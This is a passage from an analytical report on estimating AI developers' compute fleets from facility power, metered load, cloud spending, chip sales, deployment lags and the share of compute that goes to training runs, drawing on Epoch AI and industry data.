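If the errors are roughly lognormal, an 80% interval of a factor of 1.4 either way implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 on the log scale. That is larger than the 0.17 implied by Epoch's interval for OpenAI's entire fleet. For the total of ten equal sites with independent errors, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.08. But all ten estimates would depend on the same regression, and an error in the regression does not average out.

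Misidentifying the cooling equipment is a worse error than any of these. When Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Permits provide some of the information that images miss. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so operators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak load, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup than that, so estimates based on their permits can be too low. Permits also describe plans, which can change.

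Epoch AI used six sources to estimate the facility power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including company reports, the substations, the cooling equipment and the gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

Incomplete coverage is the larger limitation for a developer-level estimate. On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage is weakest for sites below 100 megawatts and sites outside the United States. The database also provides little information about Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. This gap matters most for estimates of Anthropic's compute. Even where a site's capacity is clear, its tenant may be secret.

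The monthly total of the database is a poor proxy on its own because it rises when Epoch finds an old site as well as when a developer opens a new one. An estimator would do better to follow a fixed set of sites with known tenants and treat growth there as a sample of the developer's growth. Even then, a finished cooling system shows only that a building can hold chips, which may arrive later.

### Capacity and the electricity actually drawn

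All the conversions so far use capacity, the most power that equipment could draw, but actual draw is lower. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data on the eight-GPU H100 server. The server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts. At Brookhaven it drew 1.8 kilowatts when idle and 8.4 in a stress test that pushed every processor to its limit. The most demanding training run averaged 7.8 kilowatts, or 76% of the rating. Estimates that assumed the full rating were off by 27% to 37%, compared with 11% for a model the researchers fitted to measured draw.

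The 1,275 watts per H100 is the 10.2-kilowatt rating divided by eight, so it is the right number to use if OpenAI got its gigawatts by adding up rated capacity. If OpenAI metered its peak power instead, the same gigawatts would run about 1.2 times as many H100s.

Operators plan around this gap. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta fitted 83,000 GB200 chips into a data center with a nominal 150 megawatts. Meta limited each chip to 960 watts, and later to 1,020, instead of the maximum of 1,200. It projected that a cut from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce a chip's performance by only 5%, so a larger number of slower chips can do more total work with the same power.

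The result is 1.81 kilowatts per chip, 14% below Epoch's 2.09. The gap may be smaller, because Meta also planned for computing equipment to use about 8% more power than the nominal figure, which would raise the result to 1.95. A developer that followed Meta's approach would have 7% to 16% more Blackwell chips per megawatt than Epoch's model allows, each running slightly below its top speed. This is good evidence about one cluster, but it's unclear how many of OpenAI's landlords do the same.

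The same paper supports Epoch's comparison of the two chip generations. Meta calculated that GB200s deliver 1.9 times the training throughput of H100s within a fixed power budget. Epoch's figures for peak speed imply 1.76 times.

For whole facilities, most public numbers still come from simulation. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of real H100 jobs every tenth of a second and used the recordings to simulate a year at two data centers. A 10-megawatt site running training and fine-tuning jobs peaked at about 73% of its rated IT power, even with every server occupied. A 1-megawatt inference site peaked at 80%. The jobs were benchmarks using models that are small by frontier standards, and a well-tuned frontier run would probably draw more.

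Their simulations also show that power draw is only loosely related to server use. At the training site, raising average server occupancy from 20% to 80% increased average power only 2.5-fold, because idle servers still draw power. In the inference tests, a server's power draw leveled off below 100 requests a second, while its text output kept rising. Past that point, a meter reading is almost useless for estimating how many operations the server performs.

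### Whether metered load can reveal training

Training and inference should have different patterns of power use. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a 2026 review, training resembles a steady industrial load from hour to hour, while inference follows daily and weekly cycles in user demand. Over a few seconds, however, training power varies more than inference power. When much of a cluster pauses at once, the site's power can drop from near its maximum to an idle floor of 20% to 25%, then recover just as fast.

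A flat power load is weak evidence of training, because a fleet that serves users can also have one. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructs the power demand of such a fleet, with 155,410 GPUs, over 185 days. Demand varied by only about 6% within an average day, because chips on standby for inference draw power while they wait.

Operators have good reason to eliminate the rapid drops, which can destabilize the grid and damage equipment. Meta's engineers wrote software that runs dummy calculations whenever a training job pauses, drawing up to 800 watts per chip. Ardestani and colleagues report that the software completely removed the training pulses from the load of a region-scale cluster. The meter still records the electricity used for these calculations, though they contribute nothing to any model.

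Short-run changes in power are a poor guide even to how many chips are busy. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that on an MIT research cluster with 448 older GPUs, changes in the number of GPUs assigned to jobs explained only 31% of the variance in five-minute power changes. The rest came from fluctuations within jobs already running.

Growth over months is easier to see. In the 155,410-GPU reconstruction, average weekly demand rose 39% between the first week and the last, in steps as new capacity came online. Outsiders rarely have a site's meter readings, but those who do could use such steps to date the arrival of new chips, which satellite images can't do well.

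In a Columbia University master's thesis, *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training*, Choi (2026) examined whether power plants near two Google data centers ran harder while Google was training its models. Google probably trained GLaM and PaLM in Mayes County, Oklahoma, from November 2021 to February 2022, and Gemini 1.0 in Council Bluffs, Iowa, from May to August 2023.

American fossil-fuel plants report their output and emissions hourly. Choi used local electricity prices to find the plants most likely to respond to a data center, because two points on the grid whose prices react to the same bottlenecks are probably close electrically. He then built a comparison group from electrically distant plants, weighted so that their combined history matched that of the close plants, and measured how far the close plants diverged from this group during training.

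Nearby coal plants each emitted 105,000 to 160,000 tonnes more carbon dioxide per month than predicted from the comparison. The excess over both events totaled 0.8 to 1.6 million tonnes. The lower figure includes only results significant at the 5% level, all of which come from Oklahoma. Gas plants showed no comparable rise.

These effects are too large for training to explain. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 chips. Even if each drew as much power as an H100 with all its overheads, the total would be about 9 megawatts. A coal plant emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so supplying 9 megawatts for a month would emit about 6,500 tonnes. Choi estimates that the two Oklahoma plants together emitted an extra 227,000 to 302,000 tonnes a month, which is 35 to 46 times as much and would require more than 300 megawatts of extra generation.

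The statistics are also fragile. The design has two nearby coal plants in Oklahoma and three in Iowa, and Choi had to infer the training sites and dates from public announcements. For Oklahoma, the months that are significant at the 5% level depend on how he measures emissions. Only December 2021 is significant when he uses logarithms, while November, January and February are significant when he uses tonnes.

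A campus built in 2026 can draw several hundred megawatts, so it could plausibly change the output of nearby power plants by a detectable amount. That would help show when the campus started up, but not whether it was used for training or inference.

### Official surveys of data-center electricity

Government statistics don't yet include enough detail to work out a single company's load. The main national estimate for the United States, the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), is modeled from equipment shipments and the expected electricity use of each device, and it contains no meter readings.

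The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) began three voluntary pilot surveys in March, covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington State and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. Each company had to describe only one of its data centers. In April, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published a reply in which the agency's head said he planned a mandatory survey.

The EIA proposed an annual survey on November 27. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover data centers of one megawatt or more and have about 1,400 filers. The public can comment until January 26, 2027. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) that collection would start in 2027, and that federal regulators had approved a proposal requiring utilities to list, in a register of large loads, customers that draw 50 megawatts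 or more.

The new survey could still fail. In 2024 the agency started a survey of cryptocurrency miners and stopped it after two companies sued, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

If it goes ahead and the agency publishes figures for individual sites (statistical agencies often release only totals), estimators would know each site's annual electricity use in megawatt-hours. They would still need to know how busy the chips were. An H100 server draws 1.8 kilowatts when idle and nearly 8 when training, so the same annual use could come from a large fleet that sat idle much of the time or a much smaller one that trained all year.

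## Estimating compute from cloud spending and chip sales

A developer that rents its chips pays for them by the hour, so an estimator can turn its cloud bill into a fleet size without knowing anything about power. If $S$ is annualized spending at some date and $p$ is the price of one H100e for an hour, the fleet at that date is

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{S}{p \times 8{,}760},$$

since a year has 8,760 hours. Neither input is easy to get. Companies and journalists usually report a total for the year, which isn't the spending rate at any particular date, and large developers negotiate their prices in private.

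### From a year's total to a year-end rate

Suppose spending grows at a steady log rate $g$, so that the annualized rate $t$ years after January 1 is $s_0e^{gt}$. The year's total is then $s_0(e^g-1)/g$, and the rate on December 31 is $s_0e^g$. Dividing the year-end rate by the total gives

$$\frac{g\,e^g}{e^g-1}.$$

The year-end fleet is about 1.39 times the year's average fleet when spending doubles over the year, 1.65 times when it triples and 1.85 times when it quadruples. An estimator who doesn't multiply by this ratio gets the average fleet, which is only 61% of the year-end fleet when spending triples.

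Epoch AI checks its power-based estimate for OpenAI against a spending model. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, which is 2.4 times as much. For that growth rate, the formula gives a year-end annualized rate of 1.5 times the year's spending, or about $10.2 billion at the end of 2024 and $24.5 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch's model gives a median of 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 (90% interval 297,000 to 773,000) and 1.64 million at the end of 2025 (1.14 to 2.41 million). If spending grew smoothly, those medians imply prices of about $2.30 and $1.70 per H100e-hour.

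The spending-based estimate for the end of 2025 is close to the power-based one, but the estimate for the end of 2024 is almost a third higher. Price alone probably doesn't explain the gap. For the two 2024 estimates to match, OpenAI would have had to pay about $3 an hour when one-year contracts for an H100 cost about $2. Epoch relies on the power model because the spending model needs more assumptions about how spending grew within each year.

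Later totals can also change the estimate for a past year-end. If OpenAI spends the $50 billion it plans for 2026, a smooth curve through the 2025 and 2026 totals gives a spending rate of about $27 billion a year at the end of 2025, 11% higher than the rate from the curve through the 2024 and 2025 totals.

For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch had no power figure and used spending alone. Reported cloud spending was $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Smooth growth would put the rate at the end of 2024 at $4.0 billion a year, but Epoch assumes that growth probably came somewhat later in 2025, which lowers it to $3.58 billion. The price is $1.95 per H100e-hour, with a 90% range of $1.51 to $2.52. Therefore

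$$\frac{\$3.58\text{ billion}}{\$1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 209{,}000\text{ H100e},$$

with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000. The published ranges imply that the spending rate and the price contribute almost equally to the uncertainty, so a perfect set of accounts would remove only about half the variance.

Quarterly accounts greatly reduce the run-rate problem. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending growth at fourfold a year. At that pace, the spending rate at the end of a year is 85% above the year's average, but the rate at the end of a quarter is only 18% above the quarter's average.

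### What the bill includes

Cash payments are a worse guide to compute than expenses. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* quotes a report that Anthropic burned $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, more than half of it on a one-off payment for access to data centers. That payment would be larger than the $2.5 billion Epoch uses for the whole year's cloud bill, so counting it as the cost of chips running in 2024 would more than double the estimated fleet.

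The same article, citing a source with direct knowledge of the billing, reports that Anthropic's Amazon bill was $1.35 billion for 2024 and $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025. If that is right, Amazon received a little over half of Anthropic's 2024 cloud spending. A leak like this sets a minimum for total cloud spending but doesn't show how much capacity the other suppliers provided.

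Companies' compute bills also cover different things. When Amazon or Google runs Claude for its own cloud customers, Anthropic pays for the computing and counts all the revenue. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its customers, Microsoft pays for the computing, so that cost is not in OpenAI's bill. Epoch AI estimates that such services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Comparing the two companies' bills therefore slightly overstates how many chips Anthropic controls relative to OpenAI.

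### Which price to use

Developers mostly rent compute under long contracts. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, considers five years typical, according to Epoch AI. A developer with many such contracts pays an average of the market prices when it signed them, and today's price applies only to newly added capacity.

SemiAnalysis' August 2025 survey put three-year contracts at $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so its price is also $1.30 per H100e-hour. The H200 and GB300 cost about $1.60 per H100e-hour. The price of peak speed varied little between chip generations, which helps estimators who don't know a fleet's mix of chips.

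The price varied much more by type of contract. That month, an index that blends posted and contract prices for the H100 stood at $2.90, more than twice the three-year price. An estimator who used $2.90 for a fleet on three-year contracts would miss over half the chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports a similar gap for training runs, with cost estimates based on public cloud prices about twice as high, on average, as detailed estimates based on the cost of the hardware.

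Several price series are published often enough for a monthly nowcast. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a blended index that the firm updates hourly. It also lists monthly prices by contract length since July 2025. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compiles monthly medians of posted prices at 75 providers. The investor Tunguz follows spot prices for Nvidia's B200 on the Ornn Compute Price Index.

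| Series | Price | Updated | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis composite | Blend of posted and contract prices, H100 | Hourly | $2.81 in December 2025, $2.80 in March 2026 |
| SemiAnalysis contract prices | One-year contracts, H100, middle half of range | Monthly | $1.45–2.00 in December 2025, $2.10–2.70 in April 2026 |
| Ornn, via Tunguz | Spot, B200 | Quoted weekly | $2.31 in early March 2026, $4.95 six weeks later |
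| Sarı | Posted on-demand prices, newest chips | Monthly | $2.12 in October 2024, $5.45 in November 2026 |

These series differ even on the direction of prices. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis' one-year range rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* rounds to a 40% increase. The composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 over the same period. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February, so their listed price from then on is a poor guide to what buyers would pay. Sarı's newest-chips series covers chips as different as the B300 and the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and each month's median depends on which listings are present, so some of its rise may come from a change in the chips on offer.

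Big buyers may pay far more than any of these prices when they need capacity quickly. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. If the chips are Blackwells, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, and the price works out at $4.50 per H100e-hour.

Anthropic's third-quarter bill annualizes to about $39 billion, which would pay for 2.6 million H100e at $1.70 an hour but only 1 million at $4.50. If Anthropic spent half the money at each price, the total would be 1.8 million. The even split and both prices are assumptions for illustration, and Anthropic's actual costs may be quite different.

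### Custom chips cost less

For a company that designs its own chips, even long-contract prices overstate the cost of compute. Google doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin, and Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. Epoch infers that Google DeepMind's compute costs less than $1 per H100e-hour.

Google's older TPU v6e shows the difference. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives its on-demand rental price as $2.70 an hour, or $23,700 for a year. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $4,100 for the chip. The $4,100 excludes networking, electricity and buildings, but the gap between what an outside customer pays and what the same capacity costs Google is still very wide.

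Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research. Epoch calculates that if half of this went to compute at Google's low internal cost, DeepMind would have more than a million H100e for R&D alone, which Epoch thinks may be too high. The calculation is too loose to use as an estimate because Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of the line is staff, data or compute.

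Custom chips may also explain part of the mismatch between Anthropic's power and its spending. If its spending grew smoothly from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion, the annualized rate was about $10.8 billion at the end of 2025. If Anthropic then had the 1.19 million H100e that the power model gives, it was paying about $1.03 per H100e-hour. That price would be low for Nvidia chips but is more plausible for a fleet made up largely of Amazon's Trainium chips. Faster growth late in the year would raise the implied price.

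### From chip revenue to chips

Chipmakers' accounts offer a way in from the supply side. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from the quarterly revenue of the company's "compute" business and removes the 1% to 5% it attributes to software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip types, mostly using comments from earnings calls, and divides by price:

$$\text{H100e sold} = \sum_i \frac{R \times h \times m_i}{q_i} \times \frac{s_i}{1{,}979}$$

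Here $R$ is revenue, $h$ the hardware share, $m_i$ the share of hardware revenue from chip type $i$, $q_i$ its price and $s_i$ its peak 8-bit speed in trillions of operations a second. The split matters because a dollar buys very different amounts of compute:

| Chip | Price or cost | H100e per chip | Dollars per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, 2025 | $25,600 | 1.00 | $25,600 |
| GB200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
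| TPUv7 (Google's price) | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Trainium2 (Amazon's cost) | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 |

The prices are Epoch's central estimates or figures it quotes, and the last column is calculated from them. Some Nvidia revenue also pays for server parts, so the comparison favors the custom chips. If $1 billion of sales shifts from Hopper to Blackwell, the compute estimated from that money rises by about 75%, even if Nvidia's total revenue doesn't change.

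Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check these conversions. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These errors partly cancel, so Epoch's total in H100e is only about 7% lower than the total implied by Nvidia's figures. Epoch had already adjusted its Hopper prices in light of the disclosure, so the match for Hopper is weak evidence for the method. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell is probably a better indication of the method's accuracy.

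Estimates based on sales by Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, require more guesswork. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2025. Around 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors and the rest from networking. Epoch attributes about $12 billion of the processor revenue to Google. The price per TPU comes from estimates of production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For a chip that costs $5,000 to make, a 50% margin implies a price of $10,000 and a 65% margin a price of $14,300. The same revenue implies 43% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one.

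The mix of chips shipped can matter as well as the number. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e because newer models made up more of the total. Broadcom's revenue forecasts give some warning of further growth. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter to the end of July, according to the investor site TIKR, and the company forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

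When a company doesn't publish chip revenue, estimates can be much less accurate. Epoch AI first estimated Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, mainly by scaling up from two large data centers. A month later, Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million.

Fiscal quarters cause less error than the uncertainty about prices does. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so Epoch AI converts Nvidia's sales to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each period. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the last month of a quarter accounts for 36% of the quarter's sales, rather than the third that this assumption implies.

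### Monthly signs from Taiwan

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of these chips, publishes its revenue every month, and Taiwan publishes monthly export statistics that cover servers. Both series arrive sooner than Nvidia's or Broadcom's quarterly results. Estimating chip numbers from them is harder, because TSMC's monthly total combines AI chips with phone and computer processors. If AI chips made up a quarter of its revenue, for example, a 20% jump in AI chip output would raise the total by only 5%, and a good month for phone processors could raise it by as much.

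Epoch AI has used chip sales to estimate the TSMC wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) and advanced packaging that went into chips in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Because these estimates start from chip sales, they don't provide an independent count of chips. Estimating chips from components would require the number of usable chips per wafer, which manufacturers keep secret, and the number of finished chips in storage. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia and AMD report inventories in dollars, not in number of chips.

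Export data is unreliable for particular routes. In an analysis of suspected chip smuggling, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Taiwanese servers also go to many kinds of customer, and some chips cross more than one border on their way to a data center. Taiwan's monthly figures are better evidence of whether the whole industry is speeding up than of how many chips any one developer has.

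### From the buyer to the user

Nvidia says large cloud companies account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. It attributes about 21% of Nvidia's total data-center revenue in 2025 to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and 9% each to Amazon and Google. These companies own the chips they buy, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Microsoft, for instance, supplies OpenAI but also uses its chips for its own products and for thousands of other customers.

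Suppliers occasionally give hints about a cloud customer's spending. Nvidia's annual report mentions an "AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, that contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that its second-largest customer provided 20% of its roughly $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. If that customer is OpenAI, as Epoch believes, OpenAI was paying CoreWeave about $1.6 billion a year.

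For developers inside a larger company, Epoch estimates how the parent divides its chips. At the end of 2025 Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, and Epoch assumes 69% of them, or 3.42 million, were running. Google's finance chief said about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Epoch assumes DeepMind used 35% of that half, mainly to serve business customers, and 57% of the other half. It therefore estimates that DeepMind used 1.58 million H100e, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million.

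About 60% of the variance in that estimate comes from DeepMind's share, a quarter from the delay before chips start running, and an eighth from the number of chips Google owns. Better chip-sales data would therefore do little to narrow the estimate's range.

### Chips that are not yet running

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a server manufacturer that still has to assemble it. The cloud company then has to install it. Epoch AI estimates the whole deployment lag at 0.5 to 2 quarters, though it has little direct evidence. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks".

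The lag has a large effect when the stock of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. A one-quarter lag would mean that 16 million of those were running, and a two-quarter lag would mean 12 million. Cloud spending largely avoids this problem because the expense begins when the capacity becomes available, as Anthropic's accounts show.

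Using an average lag introduces a bias. If cumulative sales grow at log rate $g$ and a chip waits a time $L$ before it starts running, the operating share of the stock is

$$E\!\left[e^{-gL}\right] \ge e^{-gE[L]}.$$

Using the average lag gives the right-hand side, which understates the fleet whenever lags vary. Chips that start quickly count for more because so much of the stock is new.

Epoch gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips start running after a year and the rest start at once. If the total stock triples every year, 56% of chips are running. Applying the average lag of eight months to every chip gives 48% instead, and applying the most common lag of one year gives 33%.

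The bias is small with more realistic lags. If half the chips take half a quarter to start running and the other half take two quarters, 72% of the stock is running, and using the average lag gives 71%. The estimate depends far more on the average itself, since an average of half a quarter would give 87% and an average of two quarters would give 58%. The average can also change suddenly. In early 2025, overheating in GB200 racks delayed many installations by months, even after cloud companies had received the servers.

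### Capital spending and signed contracts

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts expected capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion in 2026, and notes that some of it goes to future capacity and to maintaining existing systems. Amazon's total also includes warehouses. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia equipment made up only about 30% of capital spending at Microsoft and Meta in 2024, even though both companies rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips.

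Capital spending doesn't grow at the same rate as compute. The large cloud companies' spending grew about 70% in 2025, while the world's newly installed AI compute grew 2.7-fold. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 70% more spending would buy about 2.2 times as much new compute. The remaining growth presumably came from AI chips taking a larger share of the budget, or from buyers outside this group. A sharp fall in capital spending would be a warning that growth in compute was about to slow, but the level of spending is a poor measure of how much compute is running now.

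Signed contracts are even further removed from current use. Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, no CoreWeave customer outside the top two accounted for more than 10% of its revenue. If Meta was outside the top two, it was paying at most $800 million a year more than three months after signing, about a third of the contract's average rate.

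Some of Anthropic's contracted capacity hasn't begun to arrive. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that one agreement covers about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs, more than twice the capacity OpenAI attributed to Anthropic at the end of 2025. Delivery starts in 2027, so an estimate for December 2026 should exclude it. A forecaster can still use the delivery date to decide when faster growth becomes plausible.

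## How much of a developer's compute goes to training

Power and spending both measure everything a developer runs, from paying customers' chats to abandoned experiments. To get from that total to final training runs, an estimator has to multiply by up to three shares:

$$C_{\text{final}} = C_{\text{total}} \times a \times r \times f$$

Here $C_{\text{total}}$ is the compute of the whole company, $a$ is the AI lab's share of it, $r$ is the share of the lab's compute that goes to R&D, and $f$ is the share of R&D compute that goes to final training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, so their $a$ is 1. Google DeepMind's is about 46%. If DeepMind's $r$ were 50% and its $f$ were 10%, which are roughly OpenAI's values, its final training runs would use 2.3% of Google's running chips, or about 79,000 H100e out of 3.42 million.

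### From the parent company to the lab

Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's share of Google's running compute is between 32% and 67%. The firmest evidence is a statement by Google's finance chief that the company splits its compute roughly evenly between cloud and other uses, but it's unclear whether she meant power, dollars or chip speed. Epoch used its own judgment to estimate that DeepMind gets 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest.

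The cloud half includes chips that Google rents to outsiders such as Anthropic, and chips that run Google's Gemini models for business customers. Only the Gemini chips count toward DeepMind's compute. Epoch thinks they probably totaled less than 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranked Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI in AI sales to businesses, and Anthropic's entire inference capacity was probably under 1 million H100e.

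Epoch's 35% ceiling may well be too high. It puts business use of Gemini at about 600,000 H100e. About 40% of Anthropic's reported compute spending in 2025 went to inference, and the same share of its year-end fleet would be less than half a million H100e. The 35% could still be right if Google uses more chips than Anthropic to earn less money.

For the internal half, Epoch relies on Alphabet's $16.8 billion budget line for "Alphabet-level activities", which covers shared AI research as well as philanthropy and legal costs. The line was $10.5 billion in 2024. OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D in 2025, which supported about 900,000 H100e of R&D compute. Google pays less for its chips, so a similar budget could plausibly have given DeepMind around 1 million H100e for R&D.

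But 57% of the internal half is only about 975,000 H100e. If DeepMind used 1 million for R&D, that leaves nothing for running the consumer Gemini chatbot or the AI answers in Google Search, so the share would have to be higher. SemiAnalysis' estimate is also higher, with about 40% of all Google's compute going to DeepMind's training, or 80% of the internal half. However, Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and advertising systems use a lot of Meta's compute, which suggests a lower share. Because the evidence conflicts, a range of 32% to 67% seems about right.

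Epoch's range for Meta Superintelligence Labs is even wider, at 33% to 80% of Meta's running compute, and Epoch calls it "vibe-sy". The rest goes mostly to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommenders. The lab could still have received more than half of the AI chips, because the core business also includes spending on things other than AI. If, for example, 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% to the core business, the 30% not spent on AI would all belong to the core business, leaving only 21% for recommenders. The lab could then have received 49 of every 70 dollars spent on AI.

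Industry analysts provide most of the remaining evidence. SemiAnalysis attributes to the lab about half of the compute Meta added in 2025, and other commentators guessed on a podcast that recommender systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. In 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models, which gives a firmer minimum for that year of roughly 15% of its compute at the time.

A parent company can also change a lab's share of its compute suddenly by renting out chips. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in its two Colossus data centers by mid-2026, but it had rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic that May, which left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. An estimate that still attributed every chip to SpaceXAI would have been more than a quarter too high.

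### From the lab's compute to R&D

OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, or about half of its $16.3 billion cloud bill. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), also from Epoch AI, uses a figure of about $5 billion for 2024, which is nearly three-quarters of the $6.8 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. Applying the 2024 share to the 2025 cloud bill would give about $12 billion, 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate.

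For Anthropic, the S-1 is the best official evidence. The cost of running Claude for paying customers was $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, out of a compute bill of $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers therefore took at most 27% of compute cost, down from at most 44% a year earlier. (It's an upper limit presumably because the cost of serving customers can include things other than compute.)

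The other 73% includes more than training. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million, or 7% of the bill. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. An Anthropic engineer's use of Claude to write code is inference, even if the company books it as R&D. R&D compute also goes to experiments and failed runs. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed," as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

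Shares of cost may also differ from shares of chip-hours, because Anthropic pays more for short-term capacity than under its multiyear deals. If all the chips that served customers cost 50% more per hour than the rest, 27% of the cost would pay for only 20% of the chip-hours. If Anthropic charges every workload the same average price, the two shares are equal. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because the company doesn't disclose how it allocates the cost.

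The 27% may already be out of date, since Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill was larger than its bill for the whole first half. The company also expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

Before the filing, outsiders had to infer Anthropic's inference spending from its revenue. Epoch AI estimated $2.7 billion for 2025, based on reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. It interpreted the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent "training" its models as all R&D compute. The estimate was reasonable for 2025, but the margin didn't last. Applied to first-half 2026 revenue of $16.29 billion, a 40% margin would put serving costs at $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that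 revenue per dollar of compute rose from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue is a bad proxy for inference spending when prices, efficiency and demand change this fast.

The table compares the available figures. The shares are calculated from the amounts, and the OpenAI figures are the roughest.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
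| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | About 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8 billion | $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | About 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion, with internal use | At most $3.02 billion | At least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

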